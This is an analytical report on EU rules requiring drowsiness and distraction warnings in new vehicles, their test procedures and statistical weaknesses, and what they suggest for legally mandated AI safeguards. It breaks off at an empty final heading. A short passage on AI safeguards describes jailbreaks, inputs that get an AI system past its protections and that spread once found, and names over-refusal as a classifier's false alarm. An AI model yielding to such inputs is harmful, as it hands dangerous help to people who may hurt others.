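# Driver-monitoring mandates and what they teach about requiring built-in AI safeguards

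## What the car rules require and what a built-in AI safeguard is

Driver-monitoring systems estimate whether drivers are awake and looking at the road, and warn them if not. Since 7 July 2026, nearly every newly registered car, van, bus and lorry in the European Union has had to carry an advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW), which tracks where drivers look and alerts them when they look away for too long. All new vehicles have also needed a driver drowsiness and attention warning (DDAW) since July 2024. Manufacturers must build in both systems rather than leave them for buyers to order.

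The case for both rules rests on crash estimates with wide margins. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023), the distraction rule as sent to the Council, attributes between 10 and 30 per cent of European crashes to distracted road users. The Commission suspects that distraction figures are too low, because investigators struggle to establish after a crash what the driver was paying attention to. Its estimate for fatigue is 10 to 25 per cent. The FIA's *ADAC investigates sensors that could prevent crashes caused by fatigue or distraction* (2022) reports a smaller figure from ADAC, the German motoring club, which finds that tiredness, distraction and health problems together play a role in 10 per cent of serious crashes outside towns. The Commission's and ADAC's figures count different crashes, so they do not strictly contradict each other,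 but they leave the size of the problem quite uncertain.

Legislators can apply the same technique to AI products, for instance by requiring a chatbot to detect when a user is in crisis. The car rules are an example of how to write such a requirement, with dates, tests and a certification system already in place.

### The timetable and the chain from law to vehicle

The parent law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), usually called the General Safety Regulation. It sets two dates for each safety system it lists. From the first date, national authorities refuse to approve any new type of vehicle (a design that a maker submits for approval) that lacks the system. From the second, they refuse to register any new vehicle without it, including older designs still in production.

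| Warning | New types from | All new vehicles from |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness (DDAW) | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Distraction (ADDW) | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
| Distraction, small-series and special-purpose vehicles | 7 July 2026 | 7 July 2028 |

The last row comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal five weeks before the July deadline and gave small-series makers and converters of vehicles such as ambulances two more years to adapt their production. The drowsiness rule separately exempts vehicles with a design speed of 70 km/h or less. Neither rule applies to cars already on the road. Autotouring, the magazine of Luxembourg's motoring club, told its readers that they need not retrofit anything and that roadworthiness inspectors will not look for the equipment on existing cars. The warnings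 will therefore spread only as fast as Europeans replace their vehicles, whereas an AI company that runs its product on its own servers could give a new safeguard to every user on the same day.

The 2019 law names each warning and defines it in a sentence. It leaves nearly everything measurable to the Commission, which consults experts from the member states and writes a delegated regulation setting the technical requirements and test procedures. Parliament and Council then have two months to object. Once the rule is in force, a manufacturer submits a vehicle type to a national approval authority, and a technical service, the test body working for that authority, examines the documents and runs tests. If the type passes, the authority grants type approval, and the manufacturer can issue a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds to that design. A vehicle cannot be registered without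 a valid certificate.

The Commission published both detailed rules late. The parent law requires it to publish them at least 15 months before the dates in the timetable. The drowsiness rule appeared in August 2021, less than eleven months before authorities began to apply it to new vehicle types. The distraction rule appeared in November 2023, with a gap of less than eight months. Parliament and Council had set the deadlines years before the Commission set the standards. Any law that requires a safeguard before defining how well it must perform risks the same delay.

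### Two ways of monitoring a driver

*Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) distinguishes between the state a system is meant to recognise, the indicators of that state, and the sensors that measure them. For example, drowsiness is a state, blink rate is an indicator of it, and a camera is a sensor. The survey identifies five main states in the literature: drowsiness, distraction, mental workload, emotions, and being under the influence. EU law requires a warning for the first two.

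Indirect monitoring assesses the driver using signs from the vehicle. Parliament and Council included this method in the definition of the drowsiness warning, which assesses alertness "through vehicle systems analysis". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), the detailed drowsiness rule, gives two typical signs. A sleepy driver makes fewer of the tiny steering corrections that keep a car straight and more large, abrupt ones, and the car's position in its lane varies more. Both signs are easiest to detect on a long, steady drive between visible lane markings. The available technology works poorly in town, where steering changes constantly for ordinary reasons, so the rule requires the system to switch itself on only above 70 km/h.

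Direct monitoring observes the driver's body. The distraction rule does not prescribe a particular technology, but it requires the system to follow the driver's gaze. In practice, carmakers do this with an infrared camera aimed at the head and eyes.

The law started with the indirect method. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), a notice issued the day after the July deadline, briefly explains that makers got more time for the more technically demanding features. The indirect method was probably less demanding because steering and lane-position signals already exist in many cars for other purposes, whereas gaze tracking needs extra hardware in the cabin and has to work for people of different heights, faces and seating positions. The Commission called the technology immature in both rules, so immaturity alone cannot explain why the indirect method came first.

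The indirect method is also becoming less useful. As Halin and colleagues point out, speed can't be used to assess a driver while adaptive cruise control is regulating it, nor can lane position once the car is steering itself. Indicators taken from the driver remain usable but have their own gaps. ADAC found that four prototype cabin-sensing systems generally worked well but had trouble when something such as a long beard covered part of the face. Gaze is also only a proxy for attention. A driver who stares at the road while thinking about a quarrel looks attentive to a camera. The distraction rule for now covers only long visual distraction. The European Commission has committed to adopting wider requirements by July 2027, and cognitive distraction is among the subjects it will investigate.

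The 2019 law states that driver-monitoring systems should work without biometric information, including facial recognition. Read strictly, that might have ruled out cameras altogether. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) settled this by allowing the system to use camera images but not to identify the person in them. The 2019 law also requires makers to design the system to delete its data immediately after processing and keep it from third parties. n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) found even data-protection advocates satisfied with the result, while The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* described privacy advocates as wary.

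### How a detector can be wrong

Both kinds of monitoring end in a decision to warn the driver or not. Either decision can be right or wrong, depending on the driver's actual condition, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Driver is drowsy | Driver is not drowsy |
|---|---|---|
| **System warns** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **System stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

Statisticians call a miss a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system detects. It uses only the left-hand column, dividing correct warnings by the total of correct warnings and misses. If test drivers become drowsy ten times and the system warns them four of those times, its sensitivity is 40 per cent, roughly the pass mark in the drowsiness rule. A maker can nearly always raise sensitivity by letting the system react to weaker signs of drowsiness,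 but this causes more false alarms because alert drivers show weak signs too.

False alarms are a bigger problem when real cases are rare, because even a low false-alarm rate can then make most warnings wrong. In an invented example, the driver becomes drowsy on 10 of 1,000 trips, and the system catches 4 of those but also wrongly warns on 2 per cent of the other 990. Drivers then receive about 24 warnings, of which about 20 are false.

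The columns of the table also depend on knowing the driver's real condition. For drowsiness, the Commission's reference is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which test participants rate their own sleepiness in nine steps from "extremely alert" to "fighting sleep". For distraction, the rule instead defines drivers as distracted when their gaze has stayed in a specified low area of the cabin for longer than a set number of seconds.

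A definition of that kind produces nuisance alarms, which the table has no cell for. These are warnings that are correct under the rule but that the driver may well find pointless, such as when a driver on an empty, straight motorway looks down at the heating controls for slightly too long. Better cameras will not remove them, since the camera has made no mistake. According to n-tv, people who tested the new cars found the beeping annoying, which could be a reaction to false alarms or nuisance alarms. ADAC wants makers to keep false triggers as low as possible so that drivers accept the systems, but a maker could eliminate false triggers and still have customers irritated by nuisance alarms.

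### Built-in safeguards in AI products

A built-in safeguard is a protective function that the maker must put into the product and that works without the user asking for it. Parental controls that a parent has to find and switch on do not qualify, nor does a usage policy or a helpline number on a support page. Many AI companies install protective functions voluntarily, but the comparison with cars concerns only those required by law. A few legislatures have already passed laws requiring them.

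One AI safeguard is a filter that blocks dangerous requests. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, a classifier (a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into harmful and harmless) blocks the request or the answer. A miss means the user gets the instructions. A false alarm is called over-refusal, as when a chemistry student asks why a pesticide is toxic and gets no answer.

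A function that detects a suicidal user works more like the distraction warning, because both have to infer a person's state from outward signs. It infers a crisis from what the user writes, so it needs no separate sensor. When it detects a crisis, the product might show a crisis line, change how it replies or bring in a human. Some users state their intention outright, but others only hint at it, and a novelist drafting a death scene may use the same words as someone in danger. There is also no quick equivalent of the KSS. A developer can ask clinicians to label conversations, but the clinicians will sometimes disagree, and usually nobody learns what happened to the user afterwards.

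The third example, a reminder to take a break after a long session, needs only a timer, so it makes almost no technical errors. Its weakness is nuisance alarms, since a reminder after two hours is correct under the rule whether the user has been confiding in a chatbot all night or finishing a tax return.

With both cars and AI, legislators order a maker to install an imperfect detector that watches the maker's own customers. Customers complain about false alarms and nuisance alarms, but a missed detection often harms someone else, such as a pedestrian or the victim of a poisoning. A maker that can choose the detector's sensitivity therefore has a commercial reason to set it low, which is an argument for putting performance figures in the law.

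Two differences could undermine the comparison. First, a car's distraction system has a fixed set of sensors and a narrow task. It observes one seat, and testers can work through a list of places where a driver might look, from the left knee to the glove box. No such list is possible for a chatbot, which accepts any subject in many languages, often with images and files attached. Second, a driver who gets a false warning hears a beep and drives on, but a user whose harmless request is refused doesn't get an answer, so a false-alarm rate that is acceptable for warnings may be too high for refusals.

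AI products also change after sale, sometimes within weeks, and a new model may behave differently from the one that passed the test. The difference from cars is one of degree, since Parliament and Council noted in 2019 that software modifications can significantly change what a vehicle does and called for rules on updates.

Some drivers and AI users try to defeat the safeguard. Drivers have less need to, because the distraction rule lets them switch the warning off until the next start. The Commission asks makers to protect the system's failure signal against "simple unauthorised modification", which is a modest standard. People who want dangerous help from an AI system put in more effort. They look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the system to do what its safeguards should prevent. Once one person finds a wording that works, thousands of others can copy it the same day.

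## The drowsiness rule and its 40 per cent pass mark

The law defines a drowsiness warning in one sentence. To make that definition testable, the European Commission had to decide how sleepy a driver must be before the system warns, who judges the sleepiness, and how many sleepy drivers the system may miss. Its decisions are in Delegated Regulation 2021/1341, and several of them make the test easier than the 40 per cent pass mark suggests.

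### When the system must work and when it must warn

The system must begin monitoring within five minutes of the car passing 70 km/h. After that, it must work normally at speeds between 65 and 130 km/h, by day and by night. Makers need only show that it works on a multi-lane road with visible markings on both sides of the lane, in weather that does not hamper it.

The system must warn the driver when they reach 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". Makers may choose to warn at 7, "sleepy, no effort to keep awake", and may display milder information even earlier. The compulsory warning comes rather late, because performance may suffer at 7, according to *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research*, a review of sleep measures.

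Some systems first have to learn how a particular driver steers. The rule excludes this learning phase from the test results for up to 30 minutes after the conditions for switching on are met. If a driver sets off exhausted and falls asleep after 20 minutes, a system that is still learning can therefore miss it without lowering its test result.

### How a test drive is scored

No robot can imitate a tired person's steering well enough to test these systems fully, so the manufacturer has to use human participants. It needs at least ten who had no part in developing the system, and they should resemble the people who will drive the vehicle. They drive in a simulator or on a road. Road tests must have a safety backup ready to take over, such as a second driver with duplicate pedals.

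The manufacturer trains the participants to use the sleepiness scale. Once participants give a rating of 6 or more, they give another about every five minutes, and each rating covers the five minutes before it. The European Commission recommends muting the system during the drive, because a beep might wake participants up before their next rating. The manufacturer records when the warning would have sounded and compares that time with the ratings.

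| What the system does | What the participant reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warns | 7 or more just before or just after | Hit, and the run ends |
| Warns | Below 7 both before and after | False alarm |
| Stays silent | Rises to 8 or 9, and the run stops there or the next rating is again 8 or 9 | Miss |
| Stays silent | Rises to 8 or 9, then gives a 7 | Correct silence, noted as an outlier |
| Stays silent | Rises to 8 or 9, then drops below 7 | Discarded as unreliable |
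| Stays silent | Never goes above 7 | No hit or miss |

A warning counts as a hit from drowsiness level 7, but a missing warning counts as a miss only from level 8, which inflates the system's measured sensitivity. Suppose 20 participants all reach level 7 and none goes higher. If the system warns only ten of them, those ten count as hits, the other ten are not counted, and the recorded sensitivity is 100 per cent.

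The rule also treats outliers generously. In one of its examples, a participant reports 7, then 9, then 7. At 9 this person was "fighting sleep", yet the rule counts the system as correct if it gave no warning throughout. Asking for a second rating makes some sense because people give stray answers, but sleepiness can also come in waves, and a driver can leave the road during a short one.

The manufacturer may discard data for three reasons: a mistake in the test procedure, unreliable ratings, or too little data from a participant, which includes anyone who produced neither a hit nor a miss. It must do so before any statistical analysis and give the technical service documented reasons. It may not drop a participant who produced a valid hit or miss, which stops it from removing the drivers its system failed to detect as drowsy. The rule does not specify whether a manufacturer that fails with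 one group of participants may recruit another and submit only the second group's results.

### Two ways to pass

The manufacturer calculates sensitivity separately for each participant and then averages the results, so someone with one drowsy event counts as much as someone with six. The system passes if the average is above 40 per cent or if the lower end of a 90 per cent confidence interval is above 20 per cent, though both thresholds depend on the test method.

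| Test method | Average sensitivity | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, ratings at most 15 minutes apart | 40% | 20% |
| Simulator, ratings more than 15 minutes apart | 45% | 22.5% |
| Open road, ratings at most 15 minutes apart | 35% | 17.5% |
| Open road, ratings more than 15 minutes apart | 40% | 20% |

The clause introduces the open-road adjustment as one for simulators, although the adjustment itself and the worked figures beside it both refer to open roads. The European Commission does not explain why it sets a lower standard for the open-road test, which is the more realistic one. The reason may be that real driving produces messier signals, or the Commission may want to encourage manufacturers to test on open roads. The second explanation would fit the advice of Ahlström, De Winkel and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for monitoring degraded driver performance*,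 that final tests should take place in realistic settings with impairment that arises naturally.

A confidence interval allows for the luck involved in testing only a few people. By the usual formula, its lower end is:

lower bound = average − 1.645 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of participants)

The standard deviation measures how much the participants' results differ from one another. The regulation's equation for it needed a late correction, which the Council of the European Union sent to delegations in *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2021) on the day the rule was published.

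The European Commission prefers the lower-bound test because it believes the test ensures a system works equally well for all drivers. It says a lower bound of 20 per cent means that 95 per cent of participants have a sensitivity above that level. Under the usual formula this is wrong, because the interval describes the average, not individual drivers. A system that always detects drowsiness in five of ten participants and never in the other five has an average sensitivity of 50 per cent and a lower bound of about 24 per cent. It passes both tests even though half the drivers never get a warning.

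The lower-bound test also gets easier as the number of participants grows, because the bound moves closer to the average. With 100 participants and one drowsy event each, 28 detections are enough to pass. With very many participants, the pass mark approaches 20 per cent. The formula allows this, though manufacturers may well not bother, because recruiting 100 people and keeping them on the road until they are drowsy would be expensive.

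### What ten drivers can show

The smallest permitted test has ten participants with one drowsy event each. In a simulator, the average must be above 40 per cent. Four detections give exactly 40, so the system needs five. On an open road, the pass mark is 35 per cent, so four are enough. The lower-bound test does not reduce the number needed in either case.

With so few events, luck strongly affects the result. If each event is an independent chance to detect drowsiness, a system's probability of passing is as follows.

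| True sensitivity | Passes in a simulator (5 of 10) | Passes on an open road (4 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 35% |
| 40% | 37% | 62% |
| 50% | 62% | 83% |
| 60% | 83% | 95% |

A system that detects only 30 per cent of drowsy drivers has about a one-in-seven chance of passing in the simulator and better than a one-in-three chance on the road. Conversely, a system that detects 60 per cent, well above the pass mark, fails the simulator test about one time in six. A manufacturer with a decent system therefore has a reason to test more than the minimum of ten people, while one with a poor system might prefer to test only ten.

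### No limit on false alarms

The European Commission defines false alarms and cases where the system correctly stays silent alongside its formulas, but doesn't use either. No part of the acceptance test penalises a system for warning an alert driver.

A system that warned constantly would therefore meet the numerical test. Its warnings while the participant was still alert would be false alarms, which do not affect the score. Once the participant reported a 7, the next warning would count as a hit and the run would end. Every participant who became drowsy would count as 100 per cent in the average.

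Two provisions without numerical limits are meant to prevent this. Makers must design the system to "avoid or minimise the system error rate under real driving conditions". They must also give the technical service evidence that the behaviour which triggers the warning is related to drowsy driving. A technical service would surely use these provisions to reject a system that gave constant warnings. It would probably find it harder to reject one with a plausible trigger and a poor false-alarm rate, because the rule sets no maximum for that rate.

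A system that passes the drowsiness rule's test but often gives false alarms is easy to build. *Steering behavior-based fatigue detection* (Hassan Ananda Kumar, 2025), a master's thesis written with Volvo's truck division, used data collected under the rule's methods in 2022, from 44 drives by 27 drivers on an oval test track. It measured how often drivers reversed the steering wheel, counting small and large corrections separately. Three simple statistical models, which applied the same threshold to every driver, correctly classified 78 to 82 per cent of the drowsy data (their sensitivity), but they also classified 60 to 67 per cent of the non-drowsy data as drowsy. The models classified individual data points, whereas the rule counts hits and misses, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a sensitivity of about 80 per cent is double the pass mark. The thesis rejects the models because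 of their false alarms, although the pass mark alone would not have excluded them.

Hassan Ananda Kumar then built a detector that spends half an hour learning each driver's habits before looking for changes. It warns after a set number of suspicious changes within five minutes, and raising that number makes it warn less often.

| Changes needed for a warning | Sensitivity | False alarms in non-drowsy cases |
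|---|---|---|
| At least two | 76% | 5 of 27 |
| At least three | 65% | 2 of 27 |

A manufacturer might reasonably prefer the stricter setting, which lowers sensitivity by 11 percentage points but removes three of the five false alarms. Both settings pass the acceptance test comfortably, and the stricter one gets no credit for raising fewer false alarms.

The Commission may have thought a limit on false alarms unnecessary, since manufacturers already have a commercial reason to keep them down. That is a fair argument for setting a minimum sensitivity first, but it does not explain why manufacturers need not report the false-alarm rate. Alert drivers are much easier to find than drowsy ones, and a few dozen ordinary motorway trips would give a first estimate of the rate.

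### Whether drivers can judge their own sleepiness

All of these figures depend on participants' ratings of their own sleepiness. The Karolinska scale they used is simple, but evidence supports it. *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, a first-hand account of the scale's development, describes volunteers who rated themselves while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers built the scale around a top step of overpowering sleepiness that everyone would recognise. *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research* describes a later study in which 16 women rated themselves eight times a day for three days. Higher ratings went with slower reactions, more lapses of attention and changes in brain activity, with a correlation of 0.56.

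A correlation of 0.56 means that the ratings account for roughly a third of the variation in the other measures, which is useful for comparing groups of people or times of day. The drowsiness rule needs a more precise scale, because one person's choice between 7 and 8 at one moment can determine whether the result counts as a miss.

Researchers who have used the scale in cars report practical problems. *On-Road Detection of Driver Fatigue and Drowsiness during Medium-Distance Journeys* found that drivers often don't know precisely how sleepy they are. *Fusion of Optimized Indicators from Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* points out that occasional ratings miss sudden changes, and that asking for them interferes with the driver. Asking more often would catch more changes but also do more to keep the driver awake. The testers whose data Hassan Ananda Kumar used asked every ten minutes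 instead of every five, to distract the drivers less.

*Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (Wang, Ayas and colleagues, 2025) compared four datasets and found that the odds of a person being labelled drowsy were about 12 times higher under objective assessment than under self-rating. This is weak evidence against the self-rating scale, because the datasets involved different people who were tired for different reasons. In one of the two "objective" datasets, participants had exercised rather than driven, and their post-exercise data were labelled "fatigue". Wang and colleagues also warn that objective labels may produce more false positives, and they recommend using both kinds of label.

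The European Commission allows other references. A manufacturer can record brain activity or eyelid closure, or have at least three sleep experts rate videos of the participants' faces. Ratings by trained observers are common in Japan, according to *Trends and Future Prospects of the Drowsiness Detection and Estimation Technology*. But the manufacturer must show that its chosen threshold is equivalent to level 8 on the Karolinska scale, so the alternatives are still judged against self-rating.

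A more serious problem with self-rating is that drivers who do not notice they are sleepy never report an 8, so failing to warn them never counts as a miss. A warning would help these drivers most, because those who report fighting sleep already know they are sleepy.

### The case for a low first mark, and whether it has risen

In the preamble, the European Commission explains that the requirement should be "realistic and attainable" because the measurement is indirect, drowsiness affects people differently, and the technology was still relatively immature. The Commission also wanted the rule to be technology-neutral, so it required a statistical result and left the choice of signals largely to manufacturers.

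That neutrality is limited, because the rule makes driving signals the main input and treats measurements of the driver's body as optional extras. ADAC's *Aufmerksamkeits- und Müdigkeitsüberwachung* (2022) argues that sensors must measure the driver's condition directly as lane-keeping assistants spread. It also notes that carmakers had been offering drowsiness warnings for about ten years. The technology was therefore not new, though it was immature in that it did not work very well.

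The best argument for a low mark is that Parliament and Council had already fixed the dates. A mark that few manufacturers could reach would have meant postponing the requirement or refusing approval to a large share of new models. A low mark brings the software and the warning display into cheap cars as well as expensive ones, and gives manufacturers a reason to gain experience. Ahlström and colleagues partly support this approach. They say that gaps in knowledge should not delay driver monitoring, which should begin with severe cases such as microsleeps. But they also want requirements to be based on what safety needs rather than on what manufacturers can currently measure, so a low first mark fits their position only if it is temporary.

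A system can be approved even if it misses nearly six in ten of the drowsy drivers in its test. Drivers may also assume that they are fit to continue if they get no warning, and ADAC advises them not to wait for an alert before taking a break. The rule does not require manufacturers to publish their results, so a buyer cannot tell a system that scored 41 per cent from one that scored 75. This removes much of the commercial incentive to do better.

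The mark appears not to have risen since 2021. The regulation sets no higher mark for later years and no date for reviewing the first one. The Automotive Research Association of India's *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning Systems* (2023) also adopts 40 per cent, as a baseline for what it calls a "learning curve", to be revised as experience accumulates, but it sets no date either. The Indian committee did change other parts of the European rule. It lowered the activation speed for lorries and buses to 60 km/h, because most Indian transport vehicles may not exceed 80, and exempted light goods vehicles. It kept the European sensitivity figure because it had no comparable experience on which to base a different one.

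The Commission could have raised the pass mark in stages, much as Parliament and Council staggered the deadlines. For instance, it could have set the mark at 40 per cent for the first years and 60 per cent after that, and let manufacturers argue for postponing the increase if the technology failed to improve.

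## The distraction rule: where the driver looks and for how long

The drowsiness rule requires a system to infer how sleepy a driver feels. For distraction, the European Commission chose to measure how long the driver's eyes stay on the lower part of the cabin, which a camera can observe directly. That makes the distraction warning much easier to test, but a driver can be badly distracted without meeting the rule's definition.

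The rule is Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590. The Official Journal text, published in Polish as the European Commission's *Rozporządzenie delegowane Komisji (UE) 2023/2590* (2023), keeps the draft's speeds, angles and time limits. Seven months after the first deadline, the Commission published *ADDW Q&A* (2025) in response to stakeholders' questions about applying the rule. A UN regulation based on the EU text followed in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

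### Three areas and one trigger

The rule measures all directions from a single point where a typical driver's eyes would be, which in most cars is 635 millimetres above a reference point in the seat. It defines three areas from that point.

| Area | What it covers | Compulsory warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The roof, and anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead | No |
| 2 | The windscreen and windows, plus a margin of 10 degrees around them | No |
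| 3 | Everything below a plane sloping 30 degrees down from the eyes, except what is already in Area 1 or 2 | Yes |

For an object 70 centimetres ahead of the driver's eyes, the upper edge of Area 3 is about 40 centimetres below eye level. A phone in the driver's lap is well below that. A phone held up in front of the windscreen is in Area 2, so the rule requires no warning however long the driver reads it. The rule may also require no warning for a touchscreen high on the dashboard, because the screen can lie within 10 degrees of the windscreen or in a strip between Areas 2 and 3 that belongs to neither. Makers may extend Area 3 into the other two areas but don't have to.

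The 30-degree line comes from European design principles from 2008, which advise makers to put driving information no more than about 30 degrees below the driver's normal forward view. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) and the German engineering firm fka later studied driver distraction for the Commission. Their report, *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction* (Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues, 2022), suggested using the same line to detect distraction. If makers follow the 2008 advice, a driver who looks below the line is probably not looking at anything needed for driving.

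Laxton and colleagues also suggested treating the roof and the space behind the driver as distracted areas. They put "transition areas" between these and the windscreen, such as the mirrors, instruments and infotainment display, where a short look is normal but a long one may be dangerous. Stakeholders in the Commission's working group could not agree whether to require warnings for transition areas. The final rule covers instruments and screens only if they are low enough to fall within Area 3.

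This caution is reasonable. TRL's earlier study, the European Commission's *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems*, points out that a driver who stares out of a side window may be talking to a passenger or waiting at a junction for a gap in the traffic. The camera records the same gaze in both cases. A long look downwards is less ambiguous. The British Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation/Documents* (2023) describes Area 3 as where a driver would be looking at something distracting, such as a handheld phone.

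### The time limits

At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds of looking into Area 3. From 20 km/h to just below 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Manufacturers may add up to 1.5 seconds to either limit in "non-nominal" situations, which are difficult conditions that the system can still handle and that the manufacturer has declared in its documents. Sunglasses that make the eyes harder to track might be one such condition.

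| Speed | Limit | Distance covered before the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 seconds | 33 metres |
| 49 km/h | 6 seconds | 82 metres |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 49 metres |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 126 metres |

Because the time limit drops suddenly at 50 km/h, a driver just below that speed travels much further before the warning than one just above it. Makers may avoid this by applying the shorter limit at lower speeds. At 130 km/h, the extra time allowed for difficult conditions extends the distance travelled before the warning to about 180 metres.

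The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and it may grow stronger until the driver looks up. Drivers can switch it off. Makers may also suspend it automatically during partial automation, when the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching the road. They may do so only if the partial automation has its own "appropriate" driver-monitoring system, but the rule does not define "appropriate".

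### Why 3.5 seconds and not two

The best-known evidence supports a shorter limit. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, an American project that recorded drivers on real roads, found that the risk of a crash or near-crash doubled when drivers looked away for more than 2 seconds in total within a 6-second period. The risk also rose when they looked away for more than 3 seconds in total within a 15-second period. Laxton and colleagues wanted the Commission to take these findings into account, and some stakeholders favoured a 2-second limit.

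Other stakeholders in the working group said 2 seconds would be too challenging in the short term. They proposed a limit of between 3.5 and 5 seconds, plus 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions. Some opposed any limit outside the low area. According to Laxton and colleagues, these stakeholders provided no internal studies or other evidence to justify the longer limit.

The European Commission chose the shortest time in that range, granted the extra 1.5 seconds and required warnings only for Area 3. In the preamble, it cited the variety of drivers, the range of seating positions and the immaturity of the technology, the same three reasons the stakeholders had given in almost the same words. The Department for Transport notes that the Commission prepared no impact assessment for the detailed rule. Such an assessment might have estimated how many more crashes a 2-second limit would prevent than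 a 3.5-second limit. The Commission did not explain the 6-second limit in the preamble either.

The 2-second figure is less well supported than it seems, though. Laxton and colleagues call the literature inconclusive in their summary but later refer to an "established consensus" on 2 seconds. The American result also concerns the total time looking away, which may include several glances, whereas the rule times one continuous look. Carmakers also had a practical objection, telling TRL that their systems still produced too many false alarms and misses. A shorter limit presumably gives a system less time to correct a mistaken reading of the driver's gaze.

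Most ordinary glances would fit within a 2-second limit. In one experiment that Laxton and colleagues reviewed, drivers in city traffic took 1.2 seconds on average to check their mirrors and less than a second to look at a navigation system. Some harmless glances must take longer than these averages, and a 2-second limit would cause more nuisance alarms than a 3.5-second one.

The objection about nuisance alarms is strongest where drivers can still see the road from the corner of their eye, for instance while looking at something high on the dashboard, but the rule already exempts most looks of that kind. The European Commission's earlier report explains that the evidence for 2 seconds comes mainly from drivers using phones and in-car devices, who usually look down. The case for a short limit is therefore strongest in Area 3, the only area where the rule sets one.

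### What escapes the definition

The system may restart its count when the driver looks up. It must ignore very brief interruptions, such as a camera error or a flick of the eyes, but makers choose the cut-off, which must be at least 50 milliseconds. If a maker set it at a third of a second, a motorway driver could look down at a phone for 3.4 seconds, look up for half a second, and repeat this indefinitely without triggering the compulsory warning. The driver would spend 87 per cent of the time looking at the phone. In the 100-car study, the risk was already higher when drivers looked away for 20 per cent of a 15-second period.

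This is a serious omission because, according to the European Commission's earlier report, distracted drivers more often switch their gaze back and forth than look away once for a long time. According to the same report, makers found this pattern hard to detect because a driver changing lanes on a busy motorway also glances repeatedly between mirror and road. To tell the two apart, the system needs precise gaze tracking and some knowledge of what the driver is trying to do. Indicator data can help, but makers had only recently begun to use such signals.

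The rule also doesn't cover daydreaming or an upsetting phone call on a hands-free set. Laxton and colleagues found that researchers and manufacturers agreed cognitive distraction could not yet be detected reliably enough. Turning round to a child in the back seat isn't covered either, because the driver's gaze is then in Area 1. Repeated glances and looking to the rear are on the Commission's list for the wider requirements due by July 2027.

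### The spot-check

To test a system, the technical service has someone sit in the driver's seat and stare at things. The rule lists 14 zones:

- the driver's left knee, right knee and lap
- the passenger's footwell, the passenger's seat and the glove box
- the air vents to the left and right of the driver
- the instrument cluster and the buttons on the steering wheel
- the gear shifter, the heating controls, the infotainment display and the centre console

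The manufacturer proposes a spot in each zone that exists in the vehicle, within Area 3 where possible. The technical service tests every spot at 20 to 35 km/h and again at 50 to 65 km/h, for up to 28 measurements. The service may simulate the driving.

Before each measurement, the system must have classified the driver as attentive for at least 15 seconds. The driver then looks at the spot until the warning comes or until at least 3 seconds after it was due. The European Commission allows half a second for measurement error, so the system has missed the distraction if it gives no warning within 4 seconds at the higher speed or 6.5 seconds at the lower one.

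After a miss, the technical service repeats the measurement up to twice, and the driver has to behave differently each time. One warning in the two re-tests cancels the miss. If the system misses both times, it fails the whole spot-check. The European Commission justifies the re-tests by noting that any system interpreting human behaviour faces some uncertainty.

A system therefore fails only if it misses three times in a row at the same spot and speed. If it misses any one look with probability m, it does this with probability m³. With 28 measurements:

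chance of passing = (1 − m³)²⁸

| Chance of missing each look | Passes without re-tests | Passes with up to two re-tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 80% |
| 30% | under 0.01% | 46% |

The test needs some allowance for bad luck, because without re-tests a system that catches 99 per cent of looks would fail one time in four. But two re-tests are generous, because a system that misses one look in five still passes four times out of five. With a single re-test, that system would pass only 32 per cent of the time, while the 99 per cent system would pass 99.7 per cent of the time.

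The calculation assumes that all 28 measurements apply and that there is one round of testing. A cabin with only ten usable zones needs only 20 measurements, which raises the pass rate of a system that misses 30 per cent of looks from 46 per cent to 58 per cent. A system affected by daylight needs tests in both day and night conditions, which would make passing harder.

The least realistic assumption is that every look has the same, independent chance of a miss. Real systems tend to have fixed weaknesses. If the steering wheel hides the driver's eyes from the camera during a look at the left knee, the system will miss that look on the first attempt and probably on both re-tests. The spot-check is therefore good at finding a blind spot in the cabin but poor at finding general unreliability. A system that always misses one of the 28 looks and catches the rest will always fail, even though its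 average miss rate is under 4 per cent, while a system that misses 10 per cent of looks at random will nearly always pass.

The spot-check does not measure false alarms, but the driver must be attentive for 15 seconds before each look, which rules out a system that warns constantly. The numerical test for drowsiness would let such a system through. A system that beeps whenever the driver checks a mirror could still pass the spot-check, because none of the 14 zones is a mirror.

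### Drivers the spot-check leaves out

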